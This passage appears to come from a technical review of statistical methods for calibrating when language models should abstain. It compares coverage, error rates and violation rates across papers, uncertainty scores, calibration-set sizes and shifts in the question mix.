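| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.4% | 75.4% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.4% | 71.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
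| LLaMA-3.1-70B | not given | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LEC accepts up to ten percentage points more of the correct answers than the Clopper–Pearson rule. Neither column has a proven guarantee, because this version of the Clopper–Pearson rule scans every calibration score without a correction.

Qwen2.5-14B makes fewer errors than LLaMA-3.1-8B but keeps fewer of its correct answers at the 5 per cent target, so a lower base error rate doesn't always mean higher power. More of Qwen2.5-14B's errors must have low semantic entropy, which happens when a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample.

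Dong and Shinnou use "power" to mean coverage, but their TriviaQA figures for the Clopper–Pearson rule are almost certainly shares of correct answers, like those in the *LEC* paper, because the two sets of figures match to within about one percentage point. This match also means their experiments add little independent evidence.

Power figures at strict targets can also mislead because they may leave out the splits in which the system never answered. For Vicuna-7B at a 5 per cent target, Dong and Shinnou report a power of 29.9 per cent, but the rule found a threshold in only one of 100 splits. Counting the other 99 as zero would reduce the power to 0.3 per cent. The SC-LEC paper does include such splits in its coverage figures.

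### Targets above the base error rate

In the first table, the 20 per cent target is just above the base error rate and LEC's coverage is already 99.8 per cent, so raising the target to 30 per cent changes almost nothing.

Many published results hardly test the calibration, because the error rate equals the base error rate and the power is 100 per cent. Dong and Shinnou tested seven models at five targets on TriviaQA, and 19 of the 35 combinations gave this result with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

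How easy a target is to meet also depends on the experimental setup. In Dong and Shinnou's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B had a base error rate of 12.5 per cent on TriviaQA. In the SC-LEC paper, Wang and colleagues required an exact match with an accepted answer, and the same model got 55 per cent wrong. At a 10 per cent target, the Clopper–Pearson rule accepted 83 per cent of the model's correct answers in Dong and Shinnou's setup. In Wang and colleagues' setup, which also used a different uncertainty score, Learn then Test accepted answers to 0.5 per cent of questions with the smaller set of labels.

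### Targets that few calibration sets can meet

At the other extreme, the rule finds no passing threshold in most or all splits. In Dong and Shinnou's tables, this depends on the bound as well as on the model and its score. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA at a 5 per cent target, with the same answers, scores and labels, the rule found no passing threshold in any of the 100 splits using Hoeffding's bound, but found one in every split using the Clopper–Pearson bound.

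The choice of rule also matters in the SC-LEC paper. At a 20 per cent target on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, SC-D could certify an anchor in only 2 of 100 splits and answered 0.4 per cent of questions. Learn then Test answered 26 per cent with fewer labels. Whether a target is feasible therefore depends on the model, score, rule and calibration set, and a less wasteful rule may be able to meet a target that another rule cannot.

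When only a few splits pass, their average test error can exceed the target. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, the Clopper–Pearson rule failed in 86 of 100 splits at a 5 per cent target, and the 14 that passed had an average error rate of 5.5 per cent. The only split that passed for Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA had an error rate of 5.7 per cent.

This can happen even when the threshold is safe for the pool as a whole. Suppose the 284 lowest-scoring answers in a pool include 10 wrong ones, an error rate of 3.5 per cent. A random split puts 142 of these answers in each half. The calibration half passes at a 5 per cent target with δ = 0.05 only if it contains at most two errors, which happens in about one split in twenty. The test half then contains at least eight errors, an error rate of at least 5.6 per cent, so every split that passes appears to violate the target.

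In other cases the threshold really is bad. In Wang and colleagues' example of a useless score, 40 per cent of accepted answers are wrong, against a target of 20 per cent.

Fresh labelled questions could distinguish between these two explanations for the 5.5 per cent figure, which repeated splits can't do. Neither explanation contradicts a high-probability guarantee, under which abstention counts as success. Published results at strict targets should therefore report both the average error and how many splits passed.

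### Violation rates for A-CRC-QA

Of these researchers, only Lin and Dong report violation rates for every target. The table gives their results for A-CRC-QA, averaged over LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The score is word-sequence entropy on CoQA and option entropy on MedMCQA. The last column for each benchmark shows how often the rule found no threshold.

| Target | CoQA coverage | CoQA error | CoQA violations | CoQA infeasible | MedMCQA coverage | MedMCQA error | MedMCQA violations | MedMCQA infeasible |
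|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.6% | 4.3% | 12% | 16% | 9.8% | 4.4% | 10% | 22% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 9.3% | 13% | 3% | 34.7% | 9.3% | 9% | 4% |
| 15% | 46.2% | 14.3% | 13% | 0% | 58.7% | 13.8% | 8% | 0% |
| 20% | 64.1% | 19.2% | 13% | 0% | 70.5% | 18.8% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 78.6% | 24.1% | 14% | 0% | 76.5% | 23.6% | 10% | 0% |

Strict targets greatly reduce coverage when the base error rate is high. The base error rates, inferred from the reported numbers, are about 30 per cent on CoQA and 40 per cent on MedMCQA. Lowering the CoQA target from 25 to 5 per cent reduces coverage from 79 to 12 per cent.

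Both informal rules that Lin and Dong tested at the 15 per cent target produced error rates above it, on average and in most splits. The median cut-off gave average error rates of 15.6 to 19.1 per cent across the two models and two benchmarks, and the largest threshold whose observed error was within the target gave 16.1 to 17.0 per cent. Under the Clopper–Pearson rule, the error rate exceeded the target in only 1 to 3 per cent of splits, but the models answered 35 to 55 per cent of questions, compared with 43 to 62 per cent under A-CRC-QA.

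Some of these figures also contradict each other, which is a separate problem from the earlier mismatch between the printed rule and its results. With Qwen2.5-7B on MedMCQA, the median threshold accepted 50 per cent of answers and 17.4 per cent of those were wrong, or 8.7 wrong answers per 100 questions. The Clopper–Pearson rule accepted 54.9 per cent with an error rate of 11.6 per cent, or 6.4 wrong answers per 100 questions. Lin and Dong state that every rule used the same answers, scores and splits. Under those conditions, a looser threshold accepts every answer a stricter one does, so it can't accept fewer wrong answers.

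The violation rates also look too low. On CoQA with 1,000 calibration questions, A-CRC-QA's error rate averaged 14.3 per cent across splits, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If the error rates were normally distributed, about a third of splits would exceed 15 per cent, but Lin and Dong report that 13 per cent did. Rules with larger margins have fewer violations and lower coverage, which agrees with the theory and the other experiments, but the exact violation rates are not reliable enough to rank A-CRC-QA against its competitors.

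### The effect of calibration-set size

A larger calibration set allows a smaller safety margin, so the model can answer more questions. Lin and Dong varied the size of the calibration set at a 15 per cent target, with the following results for A-CRC-QA on CoQA.

| Calibration questions | Coverage | Error rate (standard deviation) | Violations | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.8% | 12.7% (3.6) | 26% | 8% |
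| 250 | 37.2% | 13.5% (2.7) | 21% | 3% |
| 500 | 41.8% | 13.9% (2.1) | 17% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 14.3% (1.6) | 13% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 48.0% | 14.5% (1.3) | 12% | 0% |

With 100 calibration questions, the average error is furthest below the target, but violations are most common. Small calibration sets give thresholds that vary widely, so many splits can exceed the target even when the average error is below it. MedMCQA shows the same pattern, with coverage rising from 42 to 60 per cent and violations falling from 20 to 8 per cent as the calibration set grows. The doubts about the violation rates apply here too, but sampling theory predicts the shrinking standard deviation.

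In the SC-LEC experiments, extra labels helped most when the target was hard to meet and coverage was low. Increasing the labels for Learn then Test from 2,738 to 6,572 raised Qwen3-8B's coverage of CommonsenseQA from 18 to 32 per cent at a 5 per cent target, but only from 86 to 88 per cent at a 20 per cent target. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-32B and a 10 per cent target, coverage rose from 19 to 29 per cent.

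SC-D's results also depend on how the labels are divided between certifying the anchor and the final search. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA at a 20 per cent target, keeping the total number of labels fixed. Raising the ratio of certification to calibration labels from 1:3 to 3:1 increased the share of splits with a certified anchor from 87 to 100 per cent and coverage from 34 to 40 per cent.

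Dong and Shinnou report that their method is robust to a smaller calibration set. For Qwen2.5-3B on CommonsenseQA, they reduced the calibration share from half the data to a tenth, and the error rate stayed between 7.1 and 8.1 per cent at a 10 per cent target. But a confidence bound is designed to keep the error rate down when data are scarce. A smaller calibration set lowers coverage instead, and they don't report coverage for this test.

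### The models behind these results

These experiments cover models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, LLaMA-3.1, Vicuna and OpenChat families. Most have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest is LLaMA-3.1-70B. None of the experiments tests step-by-step reasoning, which Wang and colleagues switched off in the two Qwen3 models. The results therefore don't directly measure coverage for current frontier models or for models that reason at length before answering.

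Model size affects coverage but not the binomial guarantee. LLaMA-3.1-70B already keeps more than 99 per cent of its correct TriviaQA answers at a 5 per cent target, the lowest target in any of these experiments, so testing a better model would require harder questions or a lower target. For a single threshold at δ = 0.05, a 1 per cent target requires at least 299 accepted answers, all correct, compared with 59 for a 5 per cent target.

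Another way to raise coverage is to pass rejected questions to a second model. Wang and colleagues tried this in *LEC* on CommonsenseQA, with a 5 per cent target error rate. Qwen2.5-3B alone answered 20.3 per cent of questions, and adding LLaMA-3.1-8B raised this to 33.9 per cent. LLaMA-3.1-8B alone answered 33.4 per cent, so the main benefit of using both was that the smaller model handled about half of the accepted answers.

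## Experiments that exchange one uncertainty score for another

Researchers test a change of uncertainty score by keeping a model's answers and grades, computing a second score for every question, and running the same threshold rule again. The rule sets a new threshold, so the error rate among accepted answers should stay within the target. Coverage, the share of answers accepted, should rise if the new score is better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, and fall if it is worse. Published tests find both results on average, but most of them compare closely related scores.

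### Two pairs of related scores

Lin and Dong tested A-CRC-QA with different uncertainty scores, using two models and a 15 per cent target. They compared semantic entropy with word-sequence entropy on CoQA, and one minus the top option's probability with option entropy on MedMCQA.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | AUROC | Error rate | Coverage | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 14.4% | 39.1% | 49.1% |
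| CoQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Word-sequence entropy | 0.735 | 14.5% | 42.6% | 53.4% |
| CoQA | Qwen2.5-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.724 | 14.2% | 46.3% | 55.6% |
| CoQA | Qwen2.5-7B | Word-sequence entropy | 0.762 | 14.1% | 49.8% | 59.9% |
| MedMCQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | One minus top probability | 0.719 | 14.0% | 51.4% | 76.4% |
| MedMCQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Option entropy | 0.746 | 13.9% | 55.3% | 82.2% |
| MedMCQA | Qwen2.5-7B | One minus top probability | 0.756 | 13.8% | 58.8% | 82.6% |
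| MedMCQA | Qwen2.5-7B | Option entropy | 0.781 | 13.7% | 62.1% | 87.3% |

Within each pair, the error rates differ by 0.1 percentage points and coverage differs by 3.3 to 3.9 points. Per 100 questions, the system gives about 3 more right answers and about 0.5 more wrong ones with the better score. By comparison, doubling the calibration set from 500 to 1,000 questions raised coverage by 4.4 points on each benchmark.

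The error rates agree so closely because the rule loosens each threshold until the calibration error is near the target. Two scores of very different quality would probably show the same agreement, provided both had a passing threshold. Averages can also hide a difference in spread. The violation rates of 7 to 14 per cent in Lin and Dong's main results appear to be for word-sequence entropy and option entropy, because the error and coverage figures match those rows. They give no violation rate or share of infeasible splits for the weaker score in either pair. The doubts about whether the printed A-CRC-QA rule produced these results also apply here.

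The paired scores also share their inputs. Both CoQA scores use the same ten sampled responses, and both MedMCQA scores use the same four option probabilities. The two MedMCQA scores have little room to disagree. For example, if the option-entropy threshold is 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, an answer whose top option has a probability above about 0.84 always passes, and one whose top option is below 0.70 always fails, however the remaining probability is spread. If the threshold on the top probability also lies between 0.70 and 0.84, the two scores can disagree only about answers whose top probability is in that range.

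### Semantic entropy against a graph-based score

A wider gap in quality appears in *A Linear Expectation Constraint for Selective Prediction and Routing with False-Discovery Control* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026), the January 2026 version of the *LEC* paper. They ran LLaMA-3.1-70B on TriviaQA and used LEC's rule to calibrate semantic entropy and the graph-based eigenvalue score. They computed each score from 5, 10, 15 and 20 sampled answers and averaged the results over 500 random splits.

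| Score | Samples | AUROC | Error, 2% target | Power, 2% target | Error, 3% target | Power, 3% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.801 | 1.57% | 75.7% | 2.66% | 93.3% |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.825 | 1.93% | 86.7% | 2.96% | 94.9% |
| Semantic entropy | 15 | 0.838 | 1.97% | 89.0% | 2.99% | 95.5% |
| Semantic entropy | 20 | 0.840 | 1.98% | 89.3% | 3.00% | 95.5% |
| Eigenvalue score | 5 | 0.867 | 1.98% | 93.6% | 2.99% | 97.9% |
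| Eigenvalue score | 10 | 0.882 | 1.99% | 94.1% | 2.99% | 98.0% |
| Eigenvalue score | 15 | 0.885 | 1.98% | 94.3% | 2.99% | 98.2% |
| Eigenvalue score | 20 | 0.887 | 1.99% | 94.4% | 2.99% | 98.3% |

They also tested targets of 4 and 5 per cent, which makes 32 combinations of score, sample size and target in all. The average error rate did not exceed the target in any of them. The eight combinations at 5 per cent hardly test the rule, because this model gets only about 4.8 per cent of the questions wrong and the system answered nearly all of the questions.

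At the 2 per cent target, coverage depends on the choice of score. With ten samples, the reported power and error rates imply coverage of about 84 per cent for semantic entropy and 91 per cent for the eigenvalue score. With five samples, the figures are about 73 and 91 per cent. A perfect uncertainty score would reach 97 per cent. The eigenvalue score with five samples also kept more correct answers than semantic entropy with twenty, so a team using semantic entropy with five samples here would gain more by switching to the eigenvalue score than by increasing to twenty samples.

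Part of the gap at five samples probably comes from ties. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so semantic entropy takes at most seven values, and each step up in the threshold admits a large block of answers. If the next block would push the error rate over 2 per cent, the threshold cannot rise further and the error rate stays well below the target, which fits the average error of 1.57 per cent. Twenty samples allow 627 combinations, and the average error rises to 1.98 per cent. The eigenvalue score depends on graded agreement between answers, so ties limit it less.

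The differences between the scores are based on few errors. Wang and colleagues drew 8,000 questions, and at a base error rate of 4.8 per cent the pool contains about 380 wrong answers. Under the 2 per cent target, with ten samples, each score accepts roughly 130 to 150 of those wrong answers. A different set of questions could change the gap between the scores, and the 500 splits can't show by how much because they all use the same pool.

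### Fewer samples, same estimator

In *COIN*, Wang and colleagues cut the number of samples from 20 to 10 on CommonsenseQA and from 10 to 5 on TriviaQA, using LLaMA-3.1-8B and recalibrating each time. The average error rate stayed within the target. They found no loss of power on TriviaQA at any target they tested, and no significant loss on CommonsenseQA at a 15 per cent target when they cut the number from 20 to 14.

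That seems to conflict with the LLaMA-3.1-70B results, where halving the samples from ten to five reduced semantic entropy's power by 11 points. The error target may explain the difference. At a 2 per cent target, the rule has to separate the most reliable answers from one another, which it does poorly with five samples. At 5 per cent, the same change reduced the larger model's power by only 0.1 points, because the system was answering almost everything anyway. A test of using fewer samples should therefore include the strictest target the user cares about.

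### Wider exchanges, shown as curves

Wang and colleagues tested four more estimators on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-3B, the widest range of scores among these experiments. Three are the graph-based degree, eccentricity and eigenvalue scores. The fourth is a length-normalised entropy computed from the tokens of the returned answer alone. A score based on one answer's tokens and a score based on agreement between samples could rank answers quite differently, so this is a harder test than comparing two entropies of the same samples. They report that LEC's average error stayed within the target for all four and that its power exceeded that of the confidence-bound rules. But they present the results as curves, with no table of coverage or infeasible splits for each score.

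In *COIN*, Wang and colleagues calibrated the three graph-based scores on 2,000 TriviaQA questions with a range of models. They repeated the test with two graders, sentence similarity and mutual entailment, and with half or a tenth of the questions in the calibration set. The average test error stayed below the target in every test. The eigenvalue score had the best power overall, which agrees with the LLaMA-3.1-70B table.

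*COIN* counts power as zero in any trial that exceeds the target, which makes the second finding harder to interpret. Suppose one score accepts 80 per cent of correct answers but exceeds the target in 15 per cent of trials, and another accepts 75 per cent and exceeds it in 5 per cent. The first would have a power of 68 per cent and the second 71 per cent. A score could therefore rank higher because it exceeds the target less often, even if it accepts fewer correct answers. The only figure the text gives for the eigenvalue score, 56 per cent at an 11 per cent target with LLaMA-3.1-8B, comes from a comparison with conformal alignment, not with another score.

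One exchange in *COIN* made the test error on TriviaQA vary more between trials for some models. It replaced the usual semantic entropy, which weights each group of answers by its size, with a variant that uses the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in the group. Wang and colleagues still describe the risk as controlled, and suggest that those models' internal probabilities may be unreliable. When the average error is similar, a wider spread means that more trials exceed the target, so comparing only average errors, as most of these tests do, can miss this harm from changing the score.

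Both *LEC* and *COIN* also replace the model's option probabilities on CommonsenseQA with the frequencies of 20 sampled answers. The average error again stayed within the target, but in *COIN* several models could not reach the lower targets. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' capability. Ties may also contribute. If the model gives an option a probability of 0.99, all 20 samples will agree on it about 82 per cent of the time, and at 0.95 about 36 per cent of the time. When all the samples agree, the entropy is 0 in both cases, so even the strictest threshold accepts both kinds of answer. If the error rate among answers with zero entropy is above the target, the target is infeasible, even though a threshold on the original probabilities might have selected a safer subset.

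Dong and Shinnou's results add nothing to this comparison. Their abstract refers to several uncertainty estimators, but the tables they report use semantic entropy.

None of the exchanges described so far used a rule with a complete finite-sample proof for the threshold it selected, so the favourable averages are evidence only of how these rules behave on a few benchmarks. The experiments also recalibrate the threshold for each new score, so they don't measure what happens when a threshold calibrated on an old score is applied to a new one.

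### Combined scores

If two scores make different mistakes, combining them might improve the ranking. The SC-LEC paper defines two combinations. For multiple choice, it averages option entropy, the negative log-probability of the chosen option, and a term that grows as the gap between the two most likely options narrows. For TriviaQA, it averages the mean token negative log-likelihood and the entropy of the model's token predictions. The components are first put on a common scale using means and spreads from the separate selection sample, so the combined score stays independent of the labels used to certify and calibrate the threshold.

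They report no coverage or error rates for either combination, so these scores can't yet count as evidence for or against combining. The multiple-choice version is also limited in how much it can help, because all three components are functions of the same option probabilities. On a question with two options, they would rank answers identically. If the model puts 0.99 on a wrong option, every component indicates low uncertainty. A combination is more likely to help when its parts use different information, such as token probabilities and agreement between samples.

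### How differently did the scores rank the answers?

None of these papers reports the rank correlation between two scores or the share of answers accepted under both. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because exchanging one score for another tests very little if both rank the answers in almost the same order.

The reported power sets some limits on the overlap between the correct answers that two scores accept. For Qwen2.5-7B on MedMCQA, one score accepts 82.6 per cent of the correct answers and the other accepts 87.3 per cent. These shares add up to 169.9 per cent, so at least 69.9 per cent of the correct answers must pass under both scores. The table gives the same calculation for other exchanges.

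| Exchange | Model and benchmark | Correct answers accepted by each score | Least possible overlap | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic and word-sequence entropy | LLaMA-3.1-8B, CoQA | 49.1% and 53.4% | 2.5% | 49.1% |
| Semantic and word-sequence entropy | Qwen2.5-7B, CoQA | 55.6% and 59.9% | 15.5% | 55.6% |
| One minus top probability and option entropy | LLaMA-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 76.4% and 82.2% | 58.6% | 76.4% |
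| Semantic entropy and eigenvalue score, 2% target | LLaMA-3.1-70B, TriviaQA | 86.7% and 94.1% | 80.8% | 86.7% |

The published numbers for CoQA don't show how far the two entropies accept the same correct answers. The two sets could be almost identical or almost entirely different, though given how the scores work, almost identical is far more likely. For LLaMA-3.1-70B the overlap must be large, because each score accepts most of the correct answers.

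The overlap among wrong answers is more informative, but the figures hardly constrain it. At the 2 per cent target with ten samples, semantic entropy accepts about 34 per cent of LLaMA-3.1-70B's wrong answers and the eigenvalue score accepts about 38 per cent. The two sets could share no answers, in which case accepting an answer only when both scores were low would remove all of these errors and keep at least four fifths of the correct answers. If the smaller set instead lay inside the larger one, adding the eigenvalue test to semantic entropy would remove no errors. Researchers could measure the overlap from data they already have by counting the right and wrong answers that pass under each score alone and under both.

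Such a count would be more useful than a rank correlation over the whole benchmark. Two scores may agree closely on which answers are least reliable but rank the most reliable ones differently, and at a strict target only the ranking of the most reliable answers affects which answers the system accepts.

### Does AUROC predict coverage?

When compared on the same model and benchmark, uncertainty scores with a higher AUROC have had more answers accepted. In all four of Lin and Dong's pairs, the score with the higher AUROC also had the higher coverage. The eight versions of the two scores tested on LLaMA-3.1-70B rank in the same order by AUROC as by power at the 2, 3 and 4 per cent targets.

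The size of the gain is much harder to predict. At the 2 per cent target, an increase in AUROC from 0.801 to 0.825 raised power by 11 percentage points. An increase from 0.840 to 0.867 raised it by about 4 points, and one from 0.867 to 0.887 by less than 1 point. At the 5 per cent target, even an increase from 0.801 to 0.887 made almost no difference to power.

The MedMCQA figures are weak evidence on this question because the reported AUROCs don't fit the reported coverage. Let p be the share of right answers that a threshold accepts and q the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the score ordered answers at random within the accepted group and within the rejected group, then

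AUROC = (p + q) / 2

The AUROC can be lower only if the score does worse than chance inside those groups. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with option entropy, p and q are both about 82 per cent, which gives 0.82, but Lin and Dong report 0.746. All four MedMCQA rows have the same discrepancy: the implied values are 0.80 to 0.83, and the reported values are 0.72 to 0.78. Worse-than-chance ordering is an implausible explanation because their option entropy results at other targets show the error rate rising steadily with coverage. Together, those results imply an average AUROC of about 0.89 across the two models, but the reported average is 0.76. The CoQA rows pass the same check.

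A model with a higher AUROC can have lower coverage at a strict target. In the SC-LEC experiments on TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B had the lowest AUROC of the four models, 0.789, and Qwen2.5-32B had the highest, 0.842. Qwen2.5-32B also had the lower base error rate, 39 per cent compared with 50 per cent. At a 5 per cent target, however, LEC's rule answered 14.5 per cent of questions with Qwen3-32B and only 8.4 per cent with Qwen2.5-32B, and the share of errors among the answered questions was higher with Qwen2.5-32B. At a 20 per cent target, coverage was 39 per cent with Qwen3-32B and 64 per cent with Qwen2.5-32B. Coverage at a strict target depends on the few answers with the lowest uncertainty scores, which have little influence on AUROC because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers.

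At a 20 per cent target, coverage was also much lower on TriviaQA than on CommonsenseQA, although the AUROCs were similar (0.823 and 0.827 with Qwen2.5-7B). Wang and colleagues conclude that weak ranking alone doesn't explain SC-D's low coverage on TriviaQA. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because the models also make more errors on TriviaQA, and the uncertainty score is mean token negative log-likelihood there but option entropy on CommonsenseQA.

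A rough calculation can separate the effect of the base error rate from that of the ranking. At its 5 per cent target on CommonsenseQA, LEC's threshold for Qwen2.5-7B accepts 66.6 per cent of the right answers and 14.4 per cent of the wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the model gets about 45 of every 100 questions right. If the score separated right from wrong answers equally well there, accepting the same shares would give about 30 right answers and 8 wrong ones, a coverage of 38 per cent with an error rate of 20.7 per cent. Interpolating between this point and the nearest stricter threshold gives a coverage of about 37 per cent at exactly 20 per cent error.

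The next table repeats the calculation for the other models and compares it with what LEC's rule achieved on TriviaQA.

| Model | LEC coverage on CommonsenseQA | Predicted coverage with TriviaQA's base error rate | LEC coverage on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | about 37% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0% | about 63% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.7% | about 33% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | about 43% | 39.2% |

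The predictions come within about four percentage points of the actual results. So for LEC's rule at this target, the difference in base error rates accounts for nearly all of the difference in coverage. It also follows that the two scores separate right from wrong answers about equally well, each on its own benchmark. The calculation uses averages over splits, so it can't resolve differences of a few points.

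SC-D dropped much more with Qwen2.5-7B, from 67 to 0.4 per cent, because it needs an anchor with a certified margin. The median margin was 0.067 on CommonsenseQA but only 0.0006 in the two TriviaQA splits that had an anchor, so SC-D could not search further there. An AUROC of 0.82 is compatible with either result. A team comparing scores would learn more by measuring coverage at its own target, on labelled questions set aside for choosing a score.

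## Tests in which the questions, the grading or the model change

In the benchmark results so far, the calibration and test questions came from the same pool, and the grader and model stayed fixed. In real use, the questions, grader or model can change, which may break the exchangeability that the proofs assume.

### A harder mix of questions

A change in the mix of questions can raise the error rate even if the model, score and threshold stay the same and no type of question gets harder. Suppose a threshold accepts 80 per cent of answers to easy questions, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and 40 per cent of answers to hard questions, of which 25 per cent are wrong. The table shows the effect of changing only the mix.

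| Easy and hard questions | Accepted per 100 questions | Wrong among those | Accepted-answer error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 and 25 | 70 | 5.5 | 7.9% |
| 50 and 50 | 60 | 7 | 11.7% |
| 25 and 75 | 50 | 8.5 | 17.0% |

With a 10 per cent target, the threshold is safe for the first mix but not for the other two.

Salem and colleagues ran this kind of test on ARC-Challenge with a target error rate of 10 per cent and 500 random splits. Easy, medium and hard questions each made up a third of the calibration set, but half of the test questions were hard. At first they defined hard questions as those with the highest uncertainty scores, which made the result partly circular. They then repeated the test using a different model's scores to define difficulty. The table gives the share of splits in which the test error exceeded the target.

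| Model | One threshold, same mix | One threshold, harder mix | Threshold per group, harder mix | One threshold, difficulty from another model | Threshold per group, difficulty from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

Violations became more common for all three models under both definitions of difficulty. But under the first definition, the average error with one threshold was still 9.9, 8.6 and 5.1 per cent respectively, so Salem and colleagues' word for this failure, "catastrophically", is too strong.

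### Error within groups

A system can meet its error target overall and still exceed it on one kind of question. In the first row of the invented example, the overall error rate is 7.9 per cent, but a quarter of the accepted answers to hard questions are wrong. If every group's error rate is within the target, the overall rate stays within it however the mix of groups changes, but not necessarily if the questions within a group become harder.

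Salem and colleagues propose calibrating a threshold for each group. If an answer fails its own group's threshold, the system tries the threshold of the wider group that contains that group. They calibrate the wider group's threshold only on questions that the narrower groups left unanswered. They divide δ among the groups, but not among the 100 candidate thresholds they search within each group, so their proof has the same gap as the proofs for other uncorrected searches.

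On ARC-Challenge, with the mix unchanged, no split exceeded the overall target for Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, but coverage fell sharply.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Error, one threshold | Coverage, group control | Error, group control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

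With group control, Qwen3-4B gives about 32 fewer right answers and about 5 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Coverage falls by 37 percentage points, about 11 of which come from dividing δ among the groups.

Most of the benefit of group control comes from answering fewer questions. In the difficulty group with the most violations, Salem and colleagues found violation rates of 70 to 96 per cent across models and mixes with the ordinary single threshold. When they tightened that threshold until its coverage matched that of group control, the rates with the original mix were 1.0 to 2.4 per cent under both methods. With the harder mix, only Gemma-3-4B showed a clear difference, 8.6 per cent with the single threshold and 5.4 per cent with group control. Group control has the advantage of finding a suitable coverage level automatically, whereas the matched threshold needed that level as an input.

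Group control is less useful when the model is weak. On MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options per question, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no questions with either one threshold or group control. Llama-3.1-8B answered 9.1 per cent of questions with one threshold and 2.7 per cent with group control.

### Moving a threshold to another dataset

A larger change is to calibrate the threshold on one dataset and apply it to another. Kotte did this in 16 runs with six models and a 10 per cent target. The error among accepted outputs exceeded the target in 14 runs, and the other two accepted almost nothing. Four of the 16 runs moved thresholds from TriviaQA to NQ Open, where the models got 75 to 84 per cent of questions wrong. Among the answers that passed the TriviaQA threshold, 39 to 56 per cent were wrong. The other 12 runs tested extracting names from text and gave partial credit, so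 their error rates are not shares of wrong answers.

When the new questions are easier, an old threshold can instead reject too many answers. Salem and colleagues found that thresholds calibrated on hard ARC-Challenge questions accepted no answers to easy ones. Thresholds calibrated on easy questions accepted every answer to easy questions, with an error rate of 0.8 per cent. When another model's scores defined difficulty, Qwen3-4B's threshold calibrated on easy questions gave an error rate of 23.3 per cent on hard ones.

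Reweighting reuses old labels by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. It can work if the mix of questions has changed but the relation between score and correctness is still the same for similar questions. Salem and colleagues tried it when moving Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge.

| Labels used | Coverage on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro only | 29% |
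| MMLU-Pro, reweighted | 38% |
| 25 from ARC-Challenge | 0% |
| 50 from ARC-Challenge | 28% |
| 100 from ARC-Challenge | 56% |
| 500 from ARC-Challenge | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro plus 500 from ARC-Challenge | 42% |

A hundred labels from the new dataset gave more coverage than all the old labels, and adding the old labels to 500 new ones reduced coverage. Salem and colleagues don't report error rates for these transfers, so the test doesn't show whether reweighting kept the error rate within the target.

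They also report zero coverage when moving from NQ Open to TriviaQA, and conclude that thresholds do not transfer between such tasks. But coverage was also zero when they calibrated only on TriviaQA labels, so the transfer can't be the only cause.

None of these tests compares two uncertainty scores under the same change of questions. Salem and colleagues compare several scores, but only on matched splits, and Kotte reports the transfer results by model. It is therefore unknown whether some scores keep the error closer to the target than others when the questions change.

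### Adjusting the threshold during use

If the system learns whether its answers were right, it can adjust the threshold as it goes. Kotte tested a rule that does this after each question:

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (α − loss)

The step size γ was 0.01 in the main runs. The loss is the answer's error if the system answered and 0 if it abstained. In Kotte's setup a higher score means a more reliable answer, so a higher threshold is stricter. The rule as printed is therefore backwards, because a wrong answer lowers the threshold and makes the system answer more often.

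The results fit this reading. Under the rule, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 transfers, the same number as under the fixed threshold. In eight runs the system answered at least 90 per cent of inputs, with error rates of 43 to 73 per cent, and in two it answered none. Kotte attributes the failure to base error rates above the target, but a high base rate only requires the system to abstain more. These runs provide little evidence about a rule that adjusts in the right direction.

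Reversing the sign would still not control the error rate among accepted answers, because abstentions count as zero loss. The rule would limit the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, as controlling the false discovery rate does when questions arrive one at a time.

Kotte also tested gentler changes. In one test, the calibration data came from the first 60 per cent of each dataset and the test data from the rest. The error rate exceeded the target in 15 of 25 settings with a fixed threshold and in 1 with the adjusted threshold. But a rule that came to abstain on almost every question would also rarely exceed the target, and Kotte gives no coverage figures with these counts.

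A separate monitor answered only while a running statistical test supported its threshold, and its error rate exceeded the target in none of the 16 transfers. When the target was achievable, it answered 65 to 97 per cent of inputs. However, it needs the correct result for every question, including those on which the system abstained. Kotte proves that this requirement is unavoidable in the worst case. If the system receives grades only for answers it gives, no procedure that ever answers can guarantee an error rate within the target under arbitrary changes in the questions, because it must give answers before it can detect that they have become unreliable.

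### A claim of validity under shift

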